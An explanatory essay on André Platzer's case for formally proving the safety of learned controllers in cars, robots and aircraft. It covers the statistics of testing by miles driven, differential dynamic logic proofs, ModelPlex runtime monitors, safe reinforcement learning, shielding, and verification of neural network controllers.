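# André Platzer's case for proving the safety of autonomous systems that learn

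## Why does Platzer say that testing and learning cannot establish safety on their own?

André Platzer, a logician and computer scientist, argues that neither testing nor training can establish on its own that a car, an aircraft or a robot that learns is safe. In his view, such a machine should choose only among actions already proved safe. He develops methods for proving that software controlling a physical machine will never steer it into danger. He received his doctorate from the University of Oldenburg in 2008, joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh the same year, and has held a Humboldt professorship at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology since July 2022 (Platzer, 2022).

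A car controlled by software is approaching a stopped truck. The software reads the car's speed and its distance from the truck and sets the engine and brakes, and the car then moves according to the laws of physics. Computer scientists call a system in which software controls a physical process a cyber-physical system (CPS). Fulton and Platzer use a small model of such a car in *Safe AI for CPS*, an invited paper for the 2018 International Test Conference. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses to accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. Between decisions, the position p and the speed v follow the differential equations p′ = v and v′ = a + d, where a is the chosen acceleration and d is a bounded disturbance in how the engine and brakes respond. A mathematical model that combines step-by-step computation with continuous change is called a hybrid system.

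The safety requirement is that the car's position p stays below the truck's, and checking it requires analysing the software and the physics together. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs v²/2B = 40 metres to stop. A program with no coding errors will still cause a collision if it delays braking for another second when the truck is 45 metres away.

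A programmer can write the braking rule by hand, or the rule can be learned through training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Here the reward might favour a quick arrival and heavily penalise hitting the truck. A very large number of attempts produces a learned controller, often a neural network. The advantage is that nobody has to foresee every situation. But Platzer (2024) wrote in *Intersymbolic AI* that development moves from "intent", in the form of a written program, to "experience", in the form of data, and it gets harder to justify why the resulting machine is safe to use.

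Fulton and Platzer write that testing "plays an important role in ensuring safety and robustness", but that the machines are now so complicated that "achieving safety via testing alone is intractable". By formal verification, they mean building a model of the machine and writing a computer-checked proof about it. This "reduces this testing burden" by excluding whole classes of bad behaviour at design time, though tests are still needed. Their introduction makes a stronger claim about self-driving cars, that it is "completely infeasible to establish their (statistical) safety by testing". That claim rests on a single study and has aged more than the rest of their case.

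### Counting miles

The study came from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record proved anything about deaths. Americans at the time suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car has a failure rate F per mile, so that its chance of completing any given mile without a death is R = 1 − F. Its chance of completing n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. If n miles pass without a death, the confidence C that the true failure rate is no higher than F is 1 − Rⁿ, and solving for n gives

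n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or −ln(20), which is about −3.00. Because F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, so n is ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would drive that far without a death about one time in twenty. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

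That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it would have to drive to have an 80% chance of detecting that it is 20% better than human drivers. All figures below are for 95% confidence.

| What the miles are to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
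|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When they wrote, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of it, now reports 271 million miles without a driver, about two hundred times as far. It says its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the same result as an 82% reduction. For serious crashes, the company claims a 95% reduction, according to Carscoops' *Waymo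 Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

Those numbers seriously weaken the strong statement from 2018. If an 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, then about 1,025 were expected and 185 occurred. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 96 events are enough to estimate a rate to within 20%, and 185 are enough to estimate it to within about 14%. So for injuries, measuring the statistical safety of a driverless fleet by driving it has proved quite feasible.

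The argument is almost unchanged for deaths. Even if nobody had died in 271 million miles, the fleet would fall just short of the distance needed for 95% confidence. By the same method, one death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles and two deaths to about 578 million. The stronger claims still require billions of miles.

The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's national rate was about a fifth of that, at 0.77 injured people per million miles. The gap need not mean that anything is wrong, because city streets are surely more dangerous per mile than motorways, and Kalra and Paddock noted that official figures may miss a quarter of injuries.

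An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

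Platzer's 2018 paper and 2024 essay both predate these figures, so neither addresses them. He could reply that the miles were driven after release, with passengers and pedestrians carrying the risk, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show beforehand. He could also cite their warning that confirming any later change in performance would take many millions more miles, which matters for a fleet whose software keeps changing.

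The other reply is that an accident rate averages over whatever the fleet happened to meet, whereas a guarantee covers every behaviour the model allows, including ones no car has met yet. Fulton and Platzer refuse to ignore a disturbance merely because it has a probability of 5%, since it may still occur during a long drive. That is a reasonable standard for a safety proof, but a regulator who wants fewer people killed may care more about the rate, and a guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate.

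The mileage argument also doesn't support proof over other remedies. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road testing with several methods, including simulation, scenario tests, pilot studies and mathematical modelling. They expected some uncertainty to remain whatever anyone did.

### What happens between the samples

Platzer's second argument holds no matter how many miles a system is tested. A reinforcement learner usually has what he calls black-box access to the machine, meaning it can try an action and observe the outcome but has no description of why that outcome followed. Platzer wrote in 2024 that such access allows "at most statistical guarantees", even for fairly tame continuous systems.

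He cites for this a theorem that he and Edmund Clarke, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, proved in their 2007 paper *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking*. They considered algorithms that can evaluate a system's motion at any point, to any precision, but have no access to the formula behind it. They showed that no such algorithm can reliably determine whether the system reaches a bad state, even for a single stretch of smooth motion.

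An algorithm that stops has checked only finitely many points of a motion. For any safe motion, another motion can match it at those points but enter the unsafe region between two of them and come back. The algorithm reads the same values for both motions, so it gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Reading the slope at each point as well does not help, because the second motion can be smooth and have the same slopes at those points.

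Suppose a car passes close to a parked van while a sensor records the sideways clearance every half second, and two consecutive readings are both 1 metre. Without further knowledge, the car may have touched the van between them. But suppose the clearance can never change faster than 3 metres per second. In the worst case, the car moves towards the van at that rate and then away at the same rate, which leaves a clearance of (1 + 1 − 3 × 0.5)/2 = 0.25 metres. The two readings therefore prove that there was no contact. If the limit were 5 metres per second, the same formula would give a negative number, and the readings could not rule out contact unless they were taken more often.

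Platzer and Clarke proved in general that if b is a known bound on the derivative of a motion, and one evaluates the motion on a grid of spacing δ with a calculation error below ε, then the approximation is off by less than bδ + ε everywhere. A finer grid and more accurate arithmetic make this error bound as small as one likes. But b has to come from some understanding of how the system works, not from the samples.

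Trials can still provide evidence of safety. The same paper includes a proof that, under fairly mild assumptions, purely numerical methods can make the probability of a wrong verdict as low as one wants. Bounds on speed and acceleration are not hard to find for the body of a car, but it is harder to bound the effect of a learned controller. Safe test runs at 50 and 51 kilometres per hour do not establish that 50.5 is safe if a small change in the input can switch the network's choice from braking to accelerating.

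### Night instead of rain

Sampling theory assumes that the tests concern the same system that people will later use, and training data may not meet even that condition. Platzer gives the example of a neural network trained on photographs labelled "raining" or "not raining". If all the rain pictures were taken at night and all the others during the day, the network can learn to recognise night instead of rain and still classify every picture correctly. It will then fail on a wet afternoon. The underlying problem is called distribution shift, which means that the situations met in use differ from those in the training data.

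The usual precaution is to test the trained network on data held back from training. This detects a network that has merely memorised its examples, but it does not help here because the pictures held back have the same flaw as the rest.

Platzer uses this invented example to explain a familiar difficulty and does not measure how often it occurs. The example is also not a perfect fit for his remedy. He says that neural networks are better suited than logic to judging from an image whether a road is wet, and in 2018 Fulton and Platzer called it an open problem to specify formally what correct perception is. So distribution shift is a good reason not to trust learning alone, but a proof about braking does not solve it.

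### Faults that simulation and experts had missed

Platzer's interest in the subject began when he was a doctoral student, he told Luke Muehlhauser in a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI. According to the interview, *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, he saw a model of the European Train Control System, a railway signalling standard. The people who built it had picked critical values, such as the point at which a train starts to brake, more or less at random, based on a few simulations. When Platzer raised the speed a little, the model produced a collision.

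Simulation easily misses this fault. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train that goes 10% faster needs 21% more track to stop. A braking point that looks safe in every run at one speed can be fatal at a slightly higher one. The designer needs a condition that relates the braking point to speed, brakes and reaction time, and a handful of runs with particular numbers will not supply one. Platzer designed the logic behind his later proofs with such conditions in mind. The fault was in a model, however, and the interview contains no suggestion that any real train ran with that setting.

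His other example was closer to practical use. Yanni Kouskoulas, a collaborator at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, applied Platzer's proof software to the controllers of a skull-base surgery robot. The developers had followed the field's best practices and examined the controllers closely, but then had second thoughts and asked for help. Kouskoulas found and fixed two flaws. One was a timing error caused by the robot's inertia, and the other involved control actions that worked against each other in certain geometric positions.

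These are good anecdotes, but they come from the man who built the tool. Nobody counted how many faults more testing would have caught, or how often the proofs found nothing. In Muehlhauser's interview, Platzer also describes a ground robot whose unverified controller collided with obstacles in a trial run. The trial revealed the fault, and the attempt at a proof explained it by showing that the controller made no allowance for something racing out from behind a corner.

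From Platzer's account, neither the train model nor the surgical robot seems to have involved a learned controller. People chose the braking point and designed the surgical controllers. The examples therefore support a broader claim than the one about AI, which is that controlling physical machines is hard enough that even careful experts get it wrong.

In an interview about language models that write programs, recorded in Kamburjan's *On The Relationship of AI And Programs* (2023), Platzer disagreed with the common view that verification matters more when a machine wrote the code. He said programs need justification "no matter what or who came up with them". He did allow that a human programmer has at least informally convinced herself that her program is right, whereas he saw no way, in 2023, to know the intention behind a language model's code beyond the text it produced.

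### The call for intersymbolic AI

Since 2024 Platzer has made this argument under the name "intersymbolic AI". In *Intersymbolic AI* he divides the field into symbolic and subsymbolic AI, and proposes combining them so that each handles the tasks the other is bad at. Symbolic AI, such as logic and planning, consists of parts that each have a meaning, so a person can check a conclusion step by step. But someone has to write down the relevant facts by hand, and proof search becomes very hard on large problems. Subsymbolic AI, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, needs no explicit programming and makes good use of more computing power. However, no single weight in a network means anything by itself, and it is extremely hard to know whether a given answer is right.

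The essay proposes a research programme more than it reports a result, and Platzer admits that its survey of successes leans towards his own work. Some researchers have taken it up. In *Formal Methods for Intersymbolic AI*, ter Beek, Dubslaff and Schaefer (2025) refer to it as a keynote and introduce a two-day conference track built around the term "intersymbolic AI". They still list the role of formal methods in the new field among their open questions, and Schaefer works at Platzer's institute in Karlsruhe.

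For cars and robots, the roles of learning and logic are more clearly divided. Platzer told Kamburjan that learning is responsible for performing well and logic for staying safe. In the truck example, a person first writes down how the car moves and proves in which states it may still accelerate. Training then finds a good way to drive, and a check derived from the proof blocks any choice outside the permitted set.

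## How can a proof keep a learned controller safe?

The control envelope is the set of actions proved safe in each state, and a learned controller may choose any action in that set. For the car approaching a stopped truck, finding the envelope starts with describing everything the car might do.

### The car as a program

Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes such descriptions as hybrid programs, which are short programs that can contain differential equations. For the car, the program is

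(((?C; accelerate) ∪ brake); motion)∗

The semicolon means "and then". The sign ∪ means that the car can take either the action on its left or the one on its right, and the choice is left open. The question mark is a test, so a run can continue past ?C only if the condition C is true. The car may therefore accelerate only when C holds, but it may always brake. "Motion" stands for the same differential equations as before, without the disturbance for now, and the car follows them for any length of time up to the reaction time T. The star means that the whole sequence can repeat any number of times.

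The program lists the actions any controller may take, without describing the learned controller itself. The same proof therefore covers a neural network, a hand-written rule or a coin toss, as long as each picks only permitted actions.

Platzer states safety in a logic he designed for this purpose, differential dynamic logic (dL). A typical statement has the form

φ → [α]ψ

where α is a hybrid program. In words: if φ is true at the start, then ψ is true after every possible run of α. For the car, φ says that it starts far enough away to stop, and ψ says that its position p is still below the truck's position o. Because the motion can end at any moment up to T, "every possible run" includes every moment between two decisions. A proof therefore has no gaps of the kind that sampling leaves.

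### How the attempt at a proof yields C

Suppose an engineer doesn't yet know what C should be, leaves the test out, and tries to prove the car safe anyway. There are infinitely many runs, so the proof has to use induction. It needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every round of the loop. A natural candidate is that the gap exceeds the braking distance:

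o − p > v²/(2B)

This is true at the start by assumption, and whenever it is true, the car has not reached the truck. The remaining step is to show that one round of the program preserves it. The dL rule for ∪ splits this step into two tasks, one for braking and one for accelerating.

Braking does not reduce the car's safety margin. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so a gap of 45 metres leaves 5 metres to spare. After half a second of braking, the car has travelled 9.375 metres and slowed to 17.5 metres per second. The gap is now 35.625 metres and the braking distance is 30.625 metres, which still leaves 5 metres to spare.

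Accelerating breaks the invariant. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second from the same position, the gap shrinks to 34.75 metres while the braking distance grows to 44.1. The proof gets stuck on an inequality that isn't always true:

o − p − vt − At²/2 > (v + At)²/(2B), for every t up to T

As t grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the hardest case is t = T. Rearranging that case gives the missing condition C:

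o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The three terms are the distance the car covers at its present speed before the next decision, the extra distance from accelerating, and the braking distance from the higher speed. Once the engineer adds this test, the proof succeeds. Platzer considers such conditions the most valuable result of a proof apart from the proof itself, and argues that none can be overlooked, because a sound proof cannot succeed without them. Someone still has to find the invariant, which is easy here but can be very hard for a more complicated machine.

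### Sixty metres from the truck

For the car at 20 metres per second with a reaction time of half a second, C requires a gap of more than 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres. In this model the condition is no stricter than necessary, because if the car accelerates for the full half second from 54.35 metres or less, it reaches the truck whatever it does next.

The model that Fulton and Platzer use also includes the disturbance d. If it can be as large as 1 metre per second squared, the worst case is a car that speeds up at 3 instead of 2 and slows down at 4 instead of 5. Putting those values into the same formula gives the right-hand column below. (The test in their program listing leaves out the truck's position, apparently by mistake, but the monitor formula later in the paper includes it.)

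| At 20 m/s | No disturbance | Disturbance up to 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Gap needed to brake at once | 40 m | 50 m |
| Gap needed to accelerate for 0.5 s first | 54.35 m | about 68.2 m |
| May the car accelerate at a gap of 60 m? | Yes | No |

At a gap of 60 metres, the same choice by the same learned controller can be allowed or refused depending on which model the engineer proved safe. Suppose the engineer used the model without disturbance, but the real car is subject to the full disturbance throughout. The car is allowed to accelerate, starts braking half a second later with about 49.6 metres left, and hits the truck at about 8 metres per second. The proof is correct, but it assumes better braking than the real car has.

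### Why trust the program that checks the proof?

Real proofs of this kind are too long to check reliably by hand, so Platzer's group uses a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. This raises the question of what happens if the prover has a bug.

Platzer told the Future of Life Institute that the correctness of a verdict depended on about 66,000 lines of code in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X (Creighton 2018, *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*). KeYmaera X is about as large overall, but its correctness depends on a core of about 2,000 lines, a figure the project page still gives.

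*KeYmaera X* (Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) explains how the separation works. The core contains the axioms of dL and a few rules for applying them, and only the core can create a proof certificate. Everything else, including the proof-search strategies and the user interface, can only read certificates. A faulty search strategy may waste hours or fail to find a proof, but it cannot certify a false statement. This makes it safe to experiment with more aggressive automation.

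In *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*, Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017) checked that dL is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true statements to a false one. They used two established theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

Besides the 2,000 lines, one has to trust the external tools that Fulton and colleagues use to decide questions of real arithmetic, such as the inequality that produced C. KeYmaera X stores these arithmetic facts separately, so a user can check them with a different tool. Trusting the 2,000 lines and these tools is still a large improvement on trusting 66,000 lines, but no prover can establish that the model describes the car's brakes accurately.

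### Turning the proof into run-time checks

The proof about the model has to be turned into a check that a computer can run in a moving car, and that check must catch the decision to accelerate before the car carries it out. Monitoring the safety requirement itself would detect a failure only after the car has hit the truck. Monitoring the loop invariant is also too late. At 45 metres the invariant still holds, but after half a second of acceleration it has failed and the car can no longer stop.

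Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive suitable checks from the proved model. They start from a question about two states, an earlier one x and a later one x⁺: could the model have got from the first to the second? In dL this is

⟨α∗⟩(x = x⁺)

where the angle brackets mean that at least one run of α∗ ends in the given state. (Square brackets, by contrast, are about all runs.) The formula would be a perfect check, but it contains a loop and differential equations, so a car's computer couldn't evaluate it quickly.

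KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it beforehand. It reduces the loop to a single round, replaces a choice between actions with "or", turns a test into a condition and solves the differential equations. It then drops the resulting conditions that are always true, and the rest, which depend on the situation, form the run-time check. The car's computer only has to evaluate an arithmetic formula using its current measurements, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

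The prover also produces a proof that the check is correct. Some simplifying steps may make the check stricter than the original formula, but none can make it looser. The check can therefore raise false alarms, but if it passes, the original formula is true.

ModelPlex produces two checks that matter most here.

The **controller monitor** checks each decision before any command reaches the engine or brakes, by comparing the state just before the decision with the state just after it. For the car, a decision passes if the controller chose acceleration A and C holds, or if it chose braking −B and the gap exceeds the braking distance. The monitor also checks that the controller has not changed anything it doesn't control, such as the recorded speed. If the check fails, the computer discards the decision and uses an action already proved safe, which here is braking.

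This monitor would also reject an acceleration of A/2, because the program allows only A and −B. An engineer who wants to allow a wider range of actions has to include them in the model. Mitsch and Platzer do this for a water tank with capacity m and current level x, whose controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

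The **model monitor** checks whether the model allows the change in state since the previous decision. If the car was travelling at 20 metres per second and accelerated at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, it should now be travelling at 21 metres per second and be 10.25 metres further on. If the model allows a disturbance of 1 metre per second squared in either direction, any speed from 20.5 to 21.5 is acceptable, provided the distance fits the same disturbance. A reading of 19 would mean that the car is no longer behaving as the model in the proof assumes.

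The two checks differ in what they can prevent. As Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out, a computer can throw away a bad decision before it has any effect, whereas a departure from the model becomes visible only through its physical effects. (ModelPlex can also produce a prediction monitor, which asks whether a bounded departure from the model could make the next state unsafe.)

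Neither check depends on how the controller works internally. The 2025 paper *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* illustrates this with an even simpler car, whose controller sets the velocity v⁺ directly. The paper derives a monitor that checks that the controller leaves the position p unchanged and resets the clock, and that p + Tv⁺ stays above zero. These conditions are the same whether a neural network or ordinary code produced v⁺. Proving properties of the network itself is a separate and harder task.

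### Learning inside the envelope

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combine both monitors with reinforcement learning in an algorithm called Justified Speculative Control. It works with any reinforcement learning method that can choose an action and update itself afterwards. The published listing has thirteen lines, of which the first names the inputs and the last two close the loop and the program. The others work as follows:

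- **Lines 2 and 3** record the starting state as both the previous and the current state, with "do nothing" as the last action. The model monitor therefore passes in the first round.
- **Line 4** repeats everything below until the task ends.
- **Line 5** runs the model monitor on the previous state, the last action and the current state.
- **Line 6** applies if the model monitor passes. The learner chooses, but only among actions that pass the controller monitor.
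- **Lines 7 and 8** apply if the model monitor fails. The learner may then choose any action at all, because the proof no longer describes the situation.
- **Lines 9 and 10** save the current state as the previous one, carry out the chosen action and observe the new state.
- **Line 11** passes the old state, the action and the new state to the learner, which updates its policy.

(As printed, line 5 keeps using "do nothing" as the last action in every round. The formal definition in the same paper uses the action just taken, which must be what they intended.)

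"Speculative" in the name refers to the freedom in lines 7 and 8, which comes with no guarantee. The safety theorem assumes that the model is accurate, which Fulton and Platzer define to mean that whenever the controller takes an action the model permits, the real system ends up in a state that the model's differential equations allow. It also assumes that someone has proved the dL statement from which the monitors come. If both assumptions hold, every state the learner reaches is safe.

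The argument is by induction on the number of decisions, using the loop invariant from the original proof. The invariant holds in the starting state. Suppose it holds at some later decision. Because the model is accurate, the model monitor passes, and the learner can choose only an action that passes the controller monitor. The model permits that action and, by the same accuracy premise, the motion that follows. The real car has therefore done what one round of the program allows, and the original proof showed that one round preserves the invariant. So the invariant also holds at the next decision, and the car is safe wherever the invariant holds.

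This argument does not depend on what the learner has learned, so the guarantee covers the earliest attempts in training as well as the finished policy. That is an advantage over methods that examine a controller only after training. The guarantee assumes that the learner can observe the whole state directly, and the listing also assumes that at least one permitted action always exists. In the truck example, braking is always available as long as the invariant holds.

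The theorem guarantees very little about performance. A car that brakes whenever it can is safe but never reaches its destination, so the controller has to learn to make progress from the reward.

### A learner that leaves the braking to its safety net

A learner protected in this way might have no reason to learn to drive carefully. Platzer writes in his 2024 essay that a car's learner inside a safe operating regime "might merely learn to always accelerate at full speed", because the safety net will brake in time. Such a car would race towards the truck, brake hard at the last permitted moment, and speed up again as soon as C allowed it.

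This would not violate the theorem, since the car never hits the truck, but the ride would be unpleasant. It would also be dangerous if the model were slightly wrong, because a car that is always at the edge of its envelope has no spare distance when the brakes are weaker than expected, as in the collision from 60 metres.

Platzer sets two requirements for any interference with a learner. A safety analysis must identify exactly what interference is needed, and when, to keep the system safe from then on. The interference must also affect the learner's ability to learn as little as possible. ModelPlex goes a long way towards meeting the first requirement. The second is much less settled, and the theorem doesn't address it.

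Some features of the method should help. In Justified Speculative Control, the learner receives the action that the car actually carried out. If the only permitted action was to brake, the learner sees the result of braking and does not get credit for a proposal to accelerate. Platzer also suggests using the monitors as part of the reward. In the slides for his 2019 talk, he notes that a monitor can give early feedback on a bad decision, so the learner doesn't have to wait for a crash and then work out which of many earlier actions caused it. A penalty for each veto would give the learner a reason to slow down before the monitor forced it to. But somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large one could make the car drive too cautiously.

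A learner that was never allowed to accelerate close to a truck has never experienced the consequences, so removing the monitors after training would be risky. Platzer advises keeping them in use after deployment, partly because learning algorithms are hard to implement in a provably correct way.

### Simplex and shielding

The Simplex architecture, which predates this work, runs an unverified controller while all is well and switches to a simpler, verified one otherwise. Mitsch and Platzer present their monitors in a Simplex setting and acknowledge the similarity. They add a way to derive the switching condition from the safety proof, and a proof that the condition is correct. This is a substantial addition because a condition estimated by hand can be wrong in the same way as the braking points in Platzer's train example.

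Shielding is closer to Platzer's approach. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) also place a check between the learner and the world, and it too works regardless of how the learner works. They express the safety requirement in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold over time, and an algorithm then constructs the shield automatically. Like Platzer, they need some model of which actions are unsafe, which they call the main downside of their approach. They use a simplified abstraction of the environment, whereas dL proofs handle the differential equations of motion directly but cannot be fully automated in general.

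Fulton and Platzer called theirs the first approach to provably safe reinforcement learning, a claim that needs some qualification because the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of the same 2018 conference. Alshiekh and colleagues also offer some evidence about the problem of the lazy learner. In all their test scenarios, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases the shield improved learning. Those results suggest that a safety net need not harm learning, although they come from different shields and tasks.

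The two lines of work have since converged. Platzer now describes ModelPlex as a shielding technique. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, uses dL to prove shields safe when the controller can tighten their bounds as it learns more about its surroundings. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both that paper and the work of Alshiekh and colleagues.

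## How far have the proofs reached, and what do they cost?

Platzer and his collaborators have applied these methods to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ground robots and neural networks that steer vehicles. They put a proved monitor on a physical machine in only one of the cases below.

### Half a trillion regions

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing for large aircraft. It advises the pilot to change or limit the climb rate when another aircraft comes too close. A later proof, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021), lists sixteen such advisories, from "do not descend" to a climb of at least 2,500 feet per minute.

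ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores, interpolating over about half a trillion regions of possible positions and speeds, far too many to work through inside a theorem prover. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal, Platzer and four colleagues (2016) first asked a simpler question that does not involve the table. From which situations does each advisory, if the pilot follows it, prevent a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically?

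Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot can increase vertical speed by 8 feet per second every second, the aircraft reaches the required rate after 3.13 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It needs another 2.44 seconds to gain the rest of the 100 feet. The advisory is safe if the aircraft are more than about 5.6 seconds apart, and otherwise it comes too late.

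Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas of this sort for the safe region of each advisory and proved them in dL. A computer then exhaustively compared the safe regions with the table's advice. Parts of the table were provably safe, but other parts contained counterexamples, where the advice fell outside its safe region.

Advice given outside its safe region doesn't always lead to a collision, because ACAS X can issue different advice a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* therefore extends the proof to cover subsequent advisories. The work is impressive because it checked the policy engineers intended to install, not just a simplified version. But the check was a computation, not a flight test, and it assumes that pilots follow the advice.

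### From the model to machine code

A dL proof is about real numbers, but a robot's processor rounds its numbers, and translating the monitors into machine code can introduce mistakes. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) solved both problems in *VeriPhy* with a chain of computer-checked proofs.

1. KeYmaera X checks the proof that the model is safe. It then automatically generates a program that combines the monitors with a safe fallback action, and proves that program safe too.
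2. The program replaces each real number with an interval, meaning a lower and an upper bound that the processor can store exactly. If the intervals are too wide to settle whether a check passes, the program treats it as failed. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that this is sound.
3. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, turns the result into code for ordinary processors.

The longer chain requires trusting about 12,000 lines of code in the cores of two other provers, besides KeYmaera X and its arithmetic tools. It also requires assuming that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

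The team tried the result on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a laser sensor that can be wrong by 3 centimetres. The robot drove straight towards an obstacle 75 centimetres away, using either a correct controller or a faulty one designed to speed up near the obstacle. The monitor overruled the faulty controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare. The driving task was very simple, and neither controller used machine learning.

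Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, moved on to a vehicle that accelerates and follows curves. They proved that it obeys the speed limit whenever it is within a set tolerance of its next waypoint. They also proved that it can always reach that waypoint, which rules out a robot that stays safe only by never moving. The theorem does not directly cover collisions, which depend on whether the planning software put the waypoints in safe places.

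Bohrer and colleagues tested this system only in AirSim, a driving simulator, and left hardware for later. There were no safety violations. Their best controller failed the model monitor about 4% and 8% of the time on the two slower tracks, but 66% of the time on the fast one, at nearly 30 metres per second. They conclude that their assumptions hold in practice, but this overstates the result for the fast track. The full guarantee did not apply for two thirds of that drive, so its lack of violations was observed in simulation rather than guaranteed by the theorem.

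### Proving the network in advance

A monitor that vetoes bad choices needs a safe action to put in their place, and some machines have no obvious one. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid the veto by proving before deployment that the network never proposes a forbidden action. Their method, VerSAILLE, turns the controller monitor into a specification for the network:

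loop invariant → controller monitor

If the network's choice passes the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network does only what the control envelope allows. The envelope's safety proof then applies to the network for as long as it runs, provided the physical model is accurate.

Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. The inputs to such a network divide into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Existing tools use this structure to check all inputs, but they accept only linear specifications, which rules out those involving braking distance because it depends on the square of the speed.

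The second part of the work, the Mosaic algorithm, gets around this by enclosing each curve between straight lines. Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so that its braking distance is v²/10. Between 10 and 20 metres per second, the line 3v − 20 lies on this curve or at most 2.5 metres above it. Ignoring reaction time, the network has to brake whenever the gap is v²/10 or less. If a linear tool proves that the network brakes whenever the gap is 3v − 20 or less, the proof covers all of these cases, along with some in which braking isn't yet required.

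The tool may instead find that the network does not brake at 15 metres per second with a gap of 24 metres. This is a false alarm, because the car needs only 22.5 metres. Mosaic therefore gives each suspected violation to an exact solver for nonlinear arithmetic. Near the violation the network reduces to one simple formula, so the solver handles only the network's few inputs, not its hundreds of units. Mosaic also arranges the specification so the tool never explores the same input region twice. For the aircraft networks described next, this cut the number of queries from as many as 39 trillion to 19,000.

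Other researchers had trained those networks to give advice in the style of ACAS X, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them against the safe regions from Jeannin and colleagues, for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. Two were proved safe, in about 20 minutes each, and the other six were unsafe. Listing all the unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network, and each network had between 5,259 and 49,428 of them. In one case the pilot was already climbing on the system's advice when the network issued advice to descend, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, the two networks proved safe for level flight also had counterexamples.

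They also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. The network performed very well in trials, but it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space because it had never learned to cope with unlikely gusts. This supports Platzer's argument against relying on tests better than any of his stories about trains or surgical robots, because this controller was learned.

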